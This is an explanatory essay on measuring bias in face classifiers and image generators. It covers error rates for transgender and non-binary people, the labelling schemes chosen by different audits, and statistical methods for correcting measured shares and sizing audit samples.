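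Scheuerman and colleagues then needed photographs of people who had stated their own gender. Seven acquaintances, all queer, transgender or non-binary, suggested gender terms, and the team chose seven that were common as Instagram hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They collected 350 public photographs for each, 2,450 in all, from the feed of recent posts because the feed of top posts favours celebrities. Each picture had to show a single face, at least three-quarters visible and free of heavy filters, which made the test fairly easy.

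They ran the photographs through four services, counting "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The table gives each group's accuracy (true positive rate) as a percentage.

| Hashtag | Average | Microsoft | IBM | Clarifai | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #man | 97.6 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| #transman | 70.5 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 76.0 | 61.7 |
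| #woman | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 99.4 |
| #transwoman | 87.3 | 87.1 | 94.3 | 77.4 | 90.6 |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the services were wrong about 29.5% of the #transman images and 2.4% of the #man images, a twelvefold difference. Microsoft's made two errors on #man and 95 on #transman. An audit of Amazon's service that compared only #man with #woman would have found a gap of 4 percentage points. With the transgender groups included, the gap between best and worst is 37.7 points. (The paper's discussion credits Microsoft with the best result on transgender men, but its table shows that Clarifai did better.)

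The zeros follow from the two outputs; Scheuerman and colleagues did not measure them. Any product of this type would have the same zeros, so they can't help a buyer choose between products. Auditors can still measure how these products treat non-binary people, for example by checking whether different services give the same person the same label. One photograph showed an agender person in a T-shirt reading "not cis" ("cis" is short for cisgender, meaning not transgender). Three services classified this person as male, and Amazon's classified them as female.

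Confidence scores are little help. When a service reported one, the score for the chosen gender was never below 0.5, because the classifier had only two options. Clarifai's classifier gave one woman standing beside a statue a score of 0.500002 for female. An application that stores only the label would record her the same way as someone who scored 0.99.

### How far the sample can be trusted

With 350 images per group, the margin of error for transgender men is about 5 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. The way the images were chosen is a bigger concern. People who use #transman publicly identify as transgender, so the sample is missing men who keep this private. If strangers usually see those men as male, classifiers may do better on them than the table suggests.

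The hashtags also overlap. Some of the people under #man may be transgender, and some under #transman or #transwoman may also be non-binary, in which case neither "male" nor "female" is fully right. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume transgender men belong under "male". They did not break the results down by skin tone or ethnicity, so the test cannot show whether the pattern in Gender Shades, where darker-skinned women had the highest error rates, also holds among transgender people.

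They suggest that the services' training images included few transgender people, or only those with a conventional appearance. This is plausible, but they had no access to the training data. The figures also describe software from 2019.

### When 1% of the men are transgender

Suppose an audit tests men of whom 1% are transgender, and the classifier has the average accuracies in the table. Men's accuracy, as a weighted average, is then

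0.99 × 97.6 + 0.01 × 70.5 ≈ 97.3

The transgender men lower men's accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Even if the classifier misclassified all of them, it would still be 96.6%.

One of the larger audits of commercial services, by Kärkkäinen and Joo in 2019, used 3,738 images of men. At this level of accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.5 points, nearly twice the 0.3-point fall. Even an auditor who noticed the fall could not trace it to transgender men. The real effect may be smaller still, since Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.5% to 0.6% of Americans are transgender.

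### Errors that count as correct answers

The calculation assumes that the test set labels transgender men as male. In datasets such as FairFace, annotators assign the gender label by looking at the photograph, and they can make the same mistake as the classifier.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 30 of 100 transgender men as female. Annotators looking at the same photographs also label 25 of those 30 as female, and label the other 75 men as male. Because the audit treats the annotators' labels as correct, it counts the 25 shared mistakes as correct classifications of women and records five errors instead of 30.

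Even if the 100 men were later marked as transgender, the audit would report a 5% error rate for them instead of the real 30%, because it would still compare the outputs with the annotators' guesses. To measure these errors, an audit needs data on both whether a person is transgender and what gender the person reports, which Scheuerman and colleagues got from hashtags.

### A classifier with a third output

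For *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), Wu, Protopapas and colleagues built a classifier with a "non-binary" category. They collected about 2,000 photographs of 67 public figures on a Wikipedia list of people with non-binary identities. They added a racially balanced set of 12,000 images of 168 other people, 21 of them LGBTQ.

Wu and colleagues started with a two-output model that correctly classified 94.4% of test images from the dataset it was trained on. Its accuracy was 51.7% on 1,260 images from the new collections, 510 of which showed non-binary people. They then retrained the model with three outputs and combined several versions. The best combination correctly classified 90.4% of all the images and 92.0% of the images of non-binary people.

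Nearly all of the improvement came from the third output. The starting model misclassified 609 images, including all 510 of non-binary people, for whom it had no correct label. The final model misclassified 121, including 41 of non-binary people. That is 488 fewer errors, 469 of them on non-binary people. Accuracy on men and women rose only from 86.8% to 89.3%.

The 92.0% is weaker evidence that software can recognise non-binary people. The collection has about 30 photographs of each person, and Wu and colleagues do not say whether photographs of the same person appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the model could have scored well by recognising individuals. Public figures known for being non-binary may also dress and pose differently from non-binary people in general.

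Even if the final model really did recognize 92% of non-binary people, most of its "non-binary" labels would be wrong in ordinary use. It misclassified about 10.7% of men and women. If half of those errors were "non-binary" labels and 1% of a platform's users were non-binary, then among 10,000 users the model would correctly label 92 people non-binary and wrongly give that label to about 530 men and women.

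### A label for appearance

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is a test set from Meta with about 32,000 images showing 50,000 people. Its annotators, from six countries, instead recorded "perceived gender presentation", meaning how a person looked to them. They could choose more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes, attributes outside the gender binary, or "cannot be determined".

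They put 67% of people in the male category, 21% in the female category and 11% in the undetermined one. They judged 95 people, about one in 500, to be outside the binary. This is not a count of non-binary people, because a non-binary person with a conventional appearance would be in one of the larger categories, and some of the 95 may be men or women who dress unconventionally.

FACET tests models that find or describe whole people in pictures, so its results are not direct evidence about face classifiers. Gustafson and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN, a widely used model, on two tasks. They measured the share of people it located closely enough, averaged over ten levels of strictness. When the model drew a box around each person, it scored 78.3% for the male category, 75.6% for the female category and 77.0% for people outside the binary. When it traced each person's outline, it scored 72.2%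 for the male category, 70.8% for the female category and 63.0% for people outside the binary.

The lower score for outlines may be due to chance. The comparison used only people for whom FACET has a labelled outline. The smallest category's published scores at individual strictness levels are 98%, 92%, 88% and 74%, which fits a group of 50 people. A score of 74% from 50 people has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is larger than the 9 to 11 point shortfall at that level. Gustafson and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off in which more labels represent more people, but rare labels give less reliable statistics.

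### The case for two perceived categories

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) defend a two-way gender label. LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image models. The team wanted a gender label for each of the almost 200 million people in it, far too many for human annotators, so they trained a classifier with four outputs: female, male, "mixed" for bounding boxes containing people of different genders, and "unclear" for those without visible cues.

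They argue that a photograph can show how people present themselves but not their identity. Hair, clothes and facial features usually lead viewers to see someone as male or female. To label someone non-binary, a viewer would have to treat an unconventional style as a sign of identity, a subjective judgement that varies between cultures. They add that annotators rarely chose the non-binary option in FACET, and that in their own earlier work the model InternVL2-8B rarely gave the label "nonbinary". They acknowledge that their choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets.

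The argument is convincing for labels that someone assigns by looking. It does not apply to datasets whose makers can ask people about themselves, though nobody could ask 200 million people in web images. The evidence from FACET and InternVL2-8B shows only how seldom annotators and one model used a label, not how many of the people in the pictures were non-binary.

The two-way label was adequate for what Girrbach and colleagues studied. They found that images of men appeared with crime-related text more often than expected, and that the pairing of men and women with particular words in LAION-400M predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion that were trained on it. These results concern how models treat people who look male or female, so the gender those people would report matters much less.

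The classifier's high accuracy doesn't show how well it labels people with a less typical appearance. Girrbach and colleagues chose its training and test images by running three other models and, for the male, female and unclear categories, keeping only images on which all three agreed. It classified 97.2% of such images correctly. Its labels matched FACET's in 90% of cases, and they attribute the mismatches to mistakes in FACET, because several other models also disagreed with 10% to 13% of FACET's labels and some labels looked wrong on inspection. The mismatches could also arise because the models associate a narrower range of appearances with men and women than FACET's annotators did.

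InternVL2-8B is a vision-language model that produces text, so its answer can be "non-binary" or a refusal. For these models, accuracy on non-binary people is no longer zero by definition, and auditors can measure it, but they have to decide beforehand how to score a refusal. Answering that gender can't be known from a photograph is arguably the best response, but an audit that accepts only "male", "female" or "non-binary" would count it as an error. Results would also depend on which options the question lists, as CLIP's results did when OpenAI's researchers added "child" to its options.

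### What vendors have changed

Google's face-analysis service had no gender classifier when Scheuerman and colleagues examined it in 2019, but a separate feature labelled people in images as "man" or "woman". Google removed those labels in February 2020, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes Google's explanation that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". The service now returns labels such as "person".

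Microsoft closed its gender classifier to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The company said customers could misuse predictions of gender, age and similar attributes to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It kept the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind people. Outside researchers can therefore no longer test the classifier as they did in 2019, although Microsoft may still use it in its own products.

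Amazon's documentation still includes gender prediction. The sample output for AWS's *detect-faces* labels one face "Male" with 99.6% confidence. AWS warns that the prediction is not designed to categorise gender identity, and that the software might label a male actor in a long wig and earrings as female. A copy of the documentation on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl code, also advises against using the prediction for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services.

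Amazon recommends using its gender prediction for aggregate statistics, where errors on transgender people barely change the totals. If half of a platform's users were men and half were women, Amazon's 2019 accuracies for #man and #woman imply that the software would report 52.0% of users as female. If 1% of the men and 1% of the women were transgender, it would report 52.1%. But it would always report that the platform had no non-binary users. Accurate totals also don't help a person whom an application addresses or sorts by the wrong gender.

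### Objections to inferring gender at all

Some critics think that better labels and outputs would not address the underlying problem. Keyes reviewed academic research on automatic gender recognition in 2018 and, according to Scheuerman and colleagues, argued that the technology inherently excludes transgender people because it relies on physical features. Hamidi and co-authors interviewed transgender people the same year. All of them were concerned about what binary classifiers could do to their safety, freedom and wellbeing, though some also said that a correct classification could be affirming.

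Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021), in *Auto Essentialism*, trace the practice of reading gender from faces to colonial efforts to impose two genders and to theories that ranked non-European people as inferior. They conclude that gender classifiers are mature versions of much older technologies rather than immature tools that need more work.

Appearance predicts gender for most people, as the results for #man and #woman show. People disagree about whether a guess that is usually right is an acceptable substitute for asking. The software disproportionately mislabels people whom others already misgender, and they can seldom correct it or even learn which label it gave them.

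On this view, a good audit result could do harm by making a product look acceptable. If a vendor raised its accuracy for transgender men from 70% to 95%, critics would still object that its software assigns a gender to people who never gave one. Auditors who share this view could first ask whether an application needs gender at all. Scheuerman and colleagues argue, for example, that beauty advertisers would do better to look for people wearing make-up, whatever their gender.

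Error rates are still useful to the critics, because several companies sold these classifiers for years and the 70.5% figure for transgender men is among the clearest evidence of harm. Researchers had to run the software on photographs of transgender people to get that figure.

### The risk of exposing people

A dataset that marks people as transgender can reveal something they have kept private, and others could use it to train software that picks out transgender people. Scheuerman and colleagues warn that a government hostile to transgender people could use gender classifiers to target them. They also give the example of software meant to make hiring fairer. If its makers label transgender women simply as women, the software can't detect discrimination against them as transgender people, but an employer could use a transgender label to reject them.

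To protect the people in their study, Scheuerman and colleagues stored no usernames, paraphrased captions, left out services that might keep the images, including Face++, and deleted the photographs afterwards. Nobody can therefore repeat the test on the same images with a newer product. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) say in *Fairness Through Feedback* that other collections of transgender and non-binary people's photographs are also not public, because researchers typically took the images from social networks without consent.

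Auditing carries less risk than training because an audit needs the label only to sort errors into groups. The classifier being tested doesn't have to be given the label or learn to predict it. An independent evaluator could run vendors' software on photographs of people who had agreed to take part, keep the labels private, and publish error rates only for groups too large to identify anyone. Rules alone give weaker protection. FACET's terms forbid using its annotations for training, but anyone who has downloaded them could still do so. Asking for less information also helps. FHIBE, a consent-based image dataset from Sony, records self-reported pronouns.

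### Correction by the person classified

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that users should be able to overrule a gender classifier. They take no position on whether such classifiers should exist, but argue that a ban may be hard to achieve. Their software shows its guess and gives the user five seconds to replace it with "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If the user does nothing, the guess stands. They have built a prototype but report no test with users. Because they trained it on a dataset with only two gender labels, its own guesses are never "non-binary".

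One objection is that people might lie about their gender to gain an advantage, such as a discount for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti reply that no one should use these classifiers to grant or refuse a service. They discuss Giggle, an Australian app for women that used gender recognition to screen its users. The software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, but a person later reviewed her picture, classified her as a man and blocked her. She sued. Under their rule, the app could not have screened users with the software, but a human reviewer could still have blocked her.

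Quaresmini and Zanotti also consider why a company would not simply ask users for their gender. They accept that their design is slower and less automatic than an ordinary classifier, but say that fairness justifies this. That does not fully answer the question, because if a user is present to correct a guess, the company could ask first and spare the user the wrong guess. One remaining benefit is that consenting users would supply photographs with self-reported labels, which are scarce. Quaresmini and Zanotti also note that it may be unjust to leave the work of correcting the software to the people it misgenders.

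Corrections could help auditors measure errors in a product already in use, but would undercount them. If a classifier is wrong about 30% of transgender men and only half of the men it misclassifies correct it within five seconds, the logged error rate will be 15%. The log would not identify which of the corrected users were transgender unless they chose to say so. It would also leave out people in crowd photographs or images collected from the web, who never see the classifier's guess.

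## What changes when software assigns the labels?

The audits described so far mostly test a face classifier against labels that people supplied. Audits of image generators, which turn a text prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" into a picture, usually measure what share of the people pictured belong to each race and gender. The auditors use a face classifier to assign these labels, so they can report only the categories that the classifier can output.

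A generated face shows no real person, so auditors have no one to ask and no records to consult. They can pay people to label the pictures, but human labels don't guarantee finer categories. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, raters labelled 1,200 generated pictures of executives. They disagreed about gender once and about ethnicity in 14.7% of cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, thirty people labelled 100 generated pictures of financial managers. The majority judged 96 to be White and four to be non-White, and four pictures are too few to divide further.

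Larger audits need software to label faces. One study described below generated 320,000 pictures of people at work, and labelling them by FairFace's method, with three workers per face, would take 960,000 judgements. Datasets collected from the web are even larger. LAION-400M, for example, contains almost 200 million people. Auditors often choose a classifier trained on FairFace, which has more race categories than most face datasets.

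### Six races in an audit of Stable Diffusion XL

In *AI-generated faces free from racial and gender stereotypes*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) audited Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used image generator. In the classifier they built, one neural network finds the face, and the software discards any detection with a confidence score of 0.9 or less. A second network, trained on millions of face photographs, converts the face into a list of numbers. A support vector machine, a method that learns boundaries between groups of points, then assigns a race, and a separate one assigns male or female.

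They trained the support vector machines on 86,744 FairFace images and merged East Asian and Southeast Asian into "Asian", which they call a simplification. After the merge, FairFace's 10,954 validation images comprised 2,965 Asian, 2,085 White, 1,623 Latino, 1,556 Black, 1,516 Indian and 1,209 Middle Eastern faces.

On these images the classifier matched the gender label 94% of the time. It matched the race label 73% of the time with seven race categories, one percentage point better than FairFace's own classifier, and 78% with six. Asian faces were the easiest to classify, followed by Black faces, while Latino and Middle Eastern faces were the hardest.

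The merger probably helped put Asian faces at the top. Five percentage points of 10,954 images is about 550 faces. If accuracy on the other five races was the same in both tests, all 550 were Asian faces that counted as errors under seven categories and as correct under six. That is about 18% of the Asian faces, or 15% to 22% allowing for rounding in the published figures.

AlDahoul and colleagues also tested the classifier on pictures they generated with SDXL, 10,000 for each race, treating the race named in the prompt as the correct answer. The classifier was 88% accurate for race and, in a similar test, 100% accurate for gender. Only Latino faces were harder to classify than in photographs. The researchers suggest that SDXL may have learned from pictures labelled Latino that closely resemble Indian and Middle Eastern people.

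The 88% may be too high for the audit itself. AlDahoul and colleagues found that SDXL makes people of the same race look alike, especially Middle Eastern people, and that it mostly shows Middle Eastern men with beards and brown skin. Stereotyped faces are easy to classify, but when the prompt doesn't name a race, the faces may be less typical and the classifier may make more mistakes.

### What the 3% contains

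For the main test, AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures with the prompt "a photo of a person". The classifier labelled 47% of them White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian. It labelled 65% male.

Three per cent is about 300 pictures. Neither East Asian nor Southeast Asian people can make up more than that, so the finding that SDXL rarely depicts Asian people applies to both groups. But merging them hides whether one group is missing altogether, because the published result would be the same if all 300 pictures showed the other.

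How much the merger hides depends on the total share labelled Asian. AlDahoul and colleagues also generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions. In seven of these, including firefighter, journalist and TV presenter, the classifier labelled no one Asian, so both groups had a share of zero and the merger hid nothing. Among sushi chefs, 91.7% were labelled Asian, and the audit can't show whether any looked Southeast Asian. No other profession exceeded 6.5%.

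AlDahoul and colleagues ran the classifier on 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the web dataset behind SDXL, to see whether the generator had simply copied its training data. The classifier labelled 63% of the faces White and 11% Black, with an even split between male and female. They concluded that SDXL adds its own biases, such as raising the share of faces labelled Black from 11% to 33%. The classifier makes more mistakes on photographs than on generated faces, so classification errors could account for part of any difference between the two. A 22-point rise is hard to explain that way, because Black faces are among the easiest for this classifier to label. A difference of a few points in the Latino or Middle Eastern share would be much weaker evidence of added bias.

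### An equal split depends on the list

AlDahoul and colleagues then built a version of SDXL meant to draw all races equally often. They trained twelve variants, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the software pick one at random for each prompt. The target for each race was therefore 16.7% of images.

If the pictures were split equally among FairFace's original seven races, East Asian and Southeast Asian people would together make up two sevenths of them, or 28.6%, and the share of each of the other five races would fall to 14.3%.

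Neither target matches the world's population. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, which audits generators against United Nations population figures, puts the White share at around 11%.

The six categories also shaped the training pictures, which AlDahoul and colleagues made by prompting SDXL for, for example, an Asian male doctor. If SDXL usually generates an East Asian face for "Asian", the version trained on these pictures will too. A classifier with a single Asian category would still count the right share of Asians.

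The published results suggest a similar problem with two categories that AlDahoul and colleagues kept separate. When the new version drew doctors, the classifier labelled 27.7% Middle Eastern and 5.7% Latino. Together they make up 33.3%, the share expected from two of six equal groups. The combined share is 33.7% for accountants and 33.6% for pharmacists, so an audit that merged the two categories would have reported almost perfect balance. The classifier most likely labelled the majority of pictures from the Latino variants as Middle Eastern. We can't tell from the shares alone whether the generator drew Latino doctors who looked Middle Eastern or the classifier misread them.

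### The same pictures under other lists

Other teams have shortened the list of races differently. *FairGen* (2024) uses FairFace to train a classifier with four categories, one of which combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also has four categories, but combines Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces as "Others". *Ethical-Lens* has five categories, none of them for Indian faces.

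The choice of list can change which group appears largest. The table applies three of these lists to 10,000 images of computer engineers generated by SDXL, using the shares that AlDahoul and colleagues published.

| Label scheme | Shares of computer engineers (%) |
|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | White 28.3, Indian 25.3, Middle Eastern 21.1, Black 16.9, Latino 6.2, Asian 2.2 |
| *FairGen* | White, Middle Eastern or Latino 55.6, Indian 25.3, Black 16.9, Asian 2.2 |
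| *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* | Others 52.6, White 28.3, Black 16.9, Asian 2.2 |

More than half of the engineers belong to a group that includes White people under the *FairGen* categories, but to one that excludes White people under the other four-category list. A classifier without an Indian category would have to give the Indian quarter of the engineers other labels, and its results wouldn't show which ones.

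### Why one audit used four categories

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* covers 56,000 faces from eight image generators, four Western and four Chinese. The prompts asked for a portrait of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or named no emotion. The researchers labelled the faces with FairFace's classifier. They considered using five race categories but settled on four after a test on the Chicago Face Database showed much lower accuracy for Latino and Indian faces. On that database, the classifier was 90% accurate for race with four categories and 97% accurate for gender.

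They then tested whether people could tell the merged groups apart. Nineteen raters each looked at 300 generated faces, 50 for each race named in the prompts. The raters identified 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and labelled Latino faces as Middle Eastern about as often as Latino.

The researchers also measured how far apart the groups lie in the lists of numbers that FairFace's classifier computes from faces. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two groups' centres by the typical spread within the groups. This ratio was between 5.96 and 7.02 for pairs among the White, Black and Asian groups, and between 0.11 and 0.48 for pairs among the Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern groups.

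These results justify not trusting this classifier to count the three groups separately. The study also argues that no classifier could be validated for the task because people can't supply reliable labels, but the evidence for that is weaker. The raters saw generated faces, and the study notes that some generators draw Indian people who closely resemble Latinos. The distances come from the same classifier whose mistakes prompted the merger, so they are not independent evidence that the groups look alike.

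Four categories were enough for the study's main findings on race. Three generators showed White people in more than 80% of pictures. Young Black women made up 1.3% of faces on average, compared with an estimated 5.3% of the world's population. The study acknowledges that it can't detect whether a generator over- or under-represents groups within "Others".

### How accurately can software label race?

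Published accuracy figures vary widely with the test pictures. FairFace's classifier labeled 72% of the photographs correctly in AlDahoul and colleagues' seven-race test. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95.7% for the same classifier on 1,832 generated faces, where the correct answer was the race named in the prompt. CLIP reached 95.3% and DeepFace, another free tool, 88%.

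The three tools also agreed closely with one another. That is reassuring for faces generated from prompts that name a race, but the tools could all make the same mistake on less typical faces. Some auditors don't test their tool at all. *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models*, for example, assumes that DeepFace is accurate enough and lists classifier errors as a limitation.

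Auditors could instead ask a vision-language model to choose from a list of races. The experiment by Atabuzzaman and Thomas shows how much the choice of model would matter. The table gives each model's accuracy (%) on tightly cropped FairFace photographs. Two are conventional models, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5, and three are diffusion models, which fill in all the words of an answer together over several steps instead of writing them in order. Random guessing would score about 14%.

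| Model | Black | East Asian | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.4 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88.7 | 98.9 | 73.2 | 24.3 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 79.6 |
| Dream-VL | 89.4 | 90.5 | 67.6 | 43.0 | 44.7 | 31.7 | 79.2 |
| LaViDa-Dream | 85.6 | 97.5 | 25.4 | 1.1 | 16.9 | 4.6 | 55.6 |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 46.5 | 7.4 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 48.6 |

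MMaDA-MixCoT correctly identified none of the 284 Latino faces and none of the 284 Southeast Asian faces. Every answer was a valid category, so formatting errors don't explain the result. Showing the model more of the background raised its accuracy to 2.5% for Latino faces but left it at zero for Southeast Asian faces. But the better models identified Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces far more often than guessing would, which is further reason to think some software can separate these groups.

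Merging East and Southeast Asians into one category would raise some of these scores sharply. LaViDa-Dream's accuracy on Asian faces would rise from an average of 51% across the two groups to at least 93%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 54% to at least 90%. MMaDA-MixCoT's would rise much less, because it most often labelled Southeast Asian faces White (33%) or Indian (30%).

Ambiguous photographs explain some of the errors, but Atabuzzaman and Thomas point out that different models err in different directions. LaViDa-Dream labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA, which was trained the same way but uses a different language model, most often labelled them Indian (37%). If an image generator produced only Latino faces, an auditor using LaViDa-Dream would report an East Asian majority, while an auditor using LaViDa-LLaDA would report that Indians were the largest group.

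### Correcting a measured share

Auditors who know a classifier's error rates can correct the shares it produces. Write p for a group's true share of the pictures and o for the observed share, meaning the proportion of pictures to which the classifier gives that group's label. The true positive rate t is the proportion of the group's faces that get the right label. The false positive rate f is the proportion of everyone else's faces that get that label by mistake. The observed share is then

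o = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Subtracting f from both sides gives o − f = p(t − f), so

p = (o − f) / (t − f)

In a hypothetical audit, a classifier labels 3% of 10,000 generated faces Asian. It labels 90% of Asian faces correctly (its true positive rate) and labels 1% of other faces Asian (its false positive rate). The true share of Asian faces is therefore (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%, and about 98 of the 300 "Asian" labels are wrong. If the false positive rate were 3%, the true share would be zero and all 300 labels would be wrong.

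False positives matter most when a group is rare, because there are more faces outside the group to mislabel. If half of the faces in the same hypothetical audit were Asian, the 1% false positive rate would add only half a percentage point to their observed share.

The real 3% in the SDXL audit is probably not inflated in this way. The classifier assigned no Asian labels to the 70,000 pictures for seven of the professions, where a 1% false positive rate would have produced about 700. But the profession prompts asked for close-up, forward-facing portraits, and the classifier may make more mistakes on the pictures from the plainer "person" prompt.

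Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested a correction based on the same equation. They paid workers to label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators to closely approximate the true shares. For the generator StyleGAN2, the estimate from a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy was off by 4.98% of the true share. The correction cut this error to 0.62%. Three earlier papers, one by members of the same team, had reported fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, all smaller than the uncorrected error.

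Error rates can also change with the prompt. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, the classifier correctly labelled 70% of faces from prompts for happy White people and 80% from prompts for disgusted White people. If a generator drew White people in 80% of pictures for both emotions, and the classifier never labelled anyone else White, the audit would show 56% White faces for happiness and 64% for disgust. The paper reports that negative emotions shift pictures towards White faces. It argues that classifier errors don't explain this because the classifier found fewer White faces among happy people, but those errors would create an apparent shift in the same direction. Correcting for each emotion's error rate separately would show how much of the shift remains.

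Teo and colleagues studied attributes with two values. With more than two, a category's false positive rate depends on the mix of other races in the images, since a classifier may label Latino faces as Middle Eastern much more often than it does Black faces. Auditors then need the full confusion matrix, a table showing how often faces of each race get each label, and have to solve one equation per category.

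They should also measure the error rates on pictures like those in the audit, because the rates can differ between types of picture. AlDahoul and colleagues, for example, reported figures of 78% for photographs and 88% for generated faces.

### When merging is justified

The correction fails when a classifier can't tell two groups apart. The margin of error of the corrected share is the original margin divided by t − f. For an observed share of 3% in 10,000 pictures, the original margin is about 0.3 percentage points. It grows to 0.4 points when t − f is 0.89, and to nearly 7 points, more than twice the share itself, when t − f is 0.05. If t is zero, as it was for MMaDA-MixCoT on Southeast Asian faces, every face with that label is a mistake and the observed share is useless for estimating the true one.

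In such cases, a merged share can be more accurate than separate ones. Suppose a generator draws 300 East Asian people and no Southeast Asian people, and a classifier labels all 300 as Asian but splits them at random between the two categories. A seven-race audit would report about 150 of each, so the generator would wrongly appear to treat the groups equally. An audit with one Asian category would correctly report 300 Asians.

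Perceived categories are also easier to defend for generated faces than for photographs of real people. A generated face doesn't belong to a real person who might identify differently, and an audit of what viewers see needs only the race they would perceive.

Merging the groups that a classifier confuses removes the groups it recognizes poorly from the results, which limits what auditors can find out about the generator. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* dropped the separate categories for Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people for this reason. AlDahoul and colleagues kept the Latino and Middle Eastern categories, even though their classifier was least accurate on those two.

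Auditors who merge categories should say which ones and why, and whether they decided before seeing the results. They should publish the confusion matrix for the original categories, measured on generated pictures, and the number of faces the classifier put in each category before the merger, because readers can't recover those counts from a merged total. If a classifier separates two groups poorly but better than chance, the corrected shares with their margins of error are still worth reporting, because they may be enough to show that a group is almost absent.

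Auditors should also release the pictures where they can. AlDahoul and colleagues have published their data, so another team could relabel the roughly 300 Asian faces and check whether any look Southeast Asian.

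## Why not simply use more and finer categories?

Each new category divides the same test images into smaller groups, and small groups give unreliable results. Suppose a gender classifier is right for 90% of one group and 85% of another. To detect the difference, an auditor needs roughly this many images of each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the groups don't really differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. For accuracies of 90% and 85%, n is about 680.

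Kärkkäinen and Joo tested commercial services on 534 images for each combination of race and gender. With that many images per group, an auditor has about a 70% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of images needed. With 1,900 images per group, an auditor has only an even chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 88%, and an 80% chance requires about 3,800.

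FairFace also labels nine age bands. Seven races, nine age bands and two genders make 126 groups, so the 10,954 validation images would average 87 per group. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted just 22 training images of Middle Eastern women over 70 but 2,972 of White women in their twenties. If the validation images have the same mix, only about three show Middle Eastern women over 70. Giving every group 680 images would take about 86,000, nearly as many as FairFace's whole training set.

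Labelling mistakes further increase the number of images an auditor needs. If 20% of each labelled group belongs to the other, accuracies of 90% and 85% appear as 89% and 86%, and the auditor needs about 1,900 images of each group instead of 680. Finer categories tend to make such mistakes more common, since people who can tell an Asian face from a White one often can't tell a Korean face from a Japanese one.

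### Gaps produced by chance

An audit with many groups will usually find a gap between the best and the worst, even if the classifier works equally well for all of them. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% in each of fourteen groups, and the auditor tests 534 images per group. The standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 534), or 1.3 percentage points. Some groups will score above 90% by chance and others below, and with fourteen groups the highest and lowest results are 3.4 standard errors apart on average. The expected gap is therefore 4.4 points.

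The table divides 10,954 images, the size of FairFace's validation set, into equal groups. The third column shows the smallest drop from 90% accuracy that a comparison of two groups would detect with 80% power. The last column shows the expected gap between the best and worst measured accuracy if every group's true accuracy is 90%.

| Groups | Images per group | Detectable drop (points) | Gap from chance alone (points) |
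|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (gender) | 5,477 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 7 (race) | 1,565 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 14 (race and gender) | 782 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 126 (race, gender and age) | 87 | 16 | 16.5 |

The largest gaps in the 2019 test, 8.6 points for Amazon and 21.4 for IBM, are too big to be explained by chance. In the example with fourteen groups of 534, chance alone produces a gap above 6.2 points in only about one audit in twenty.

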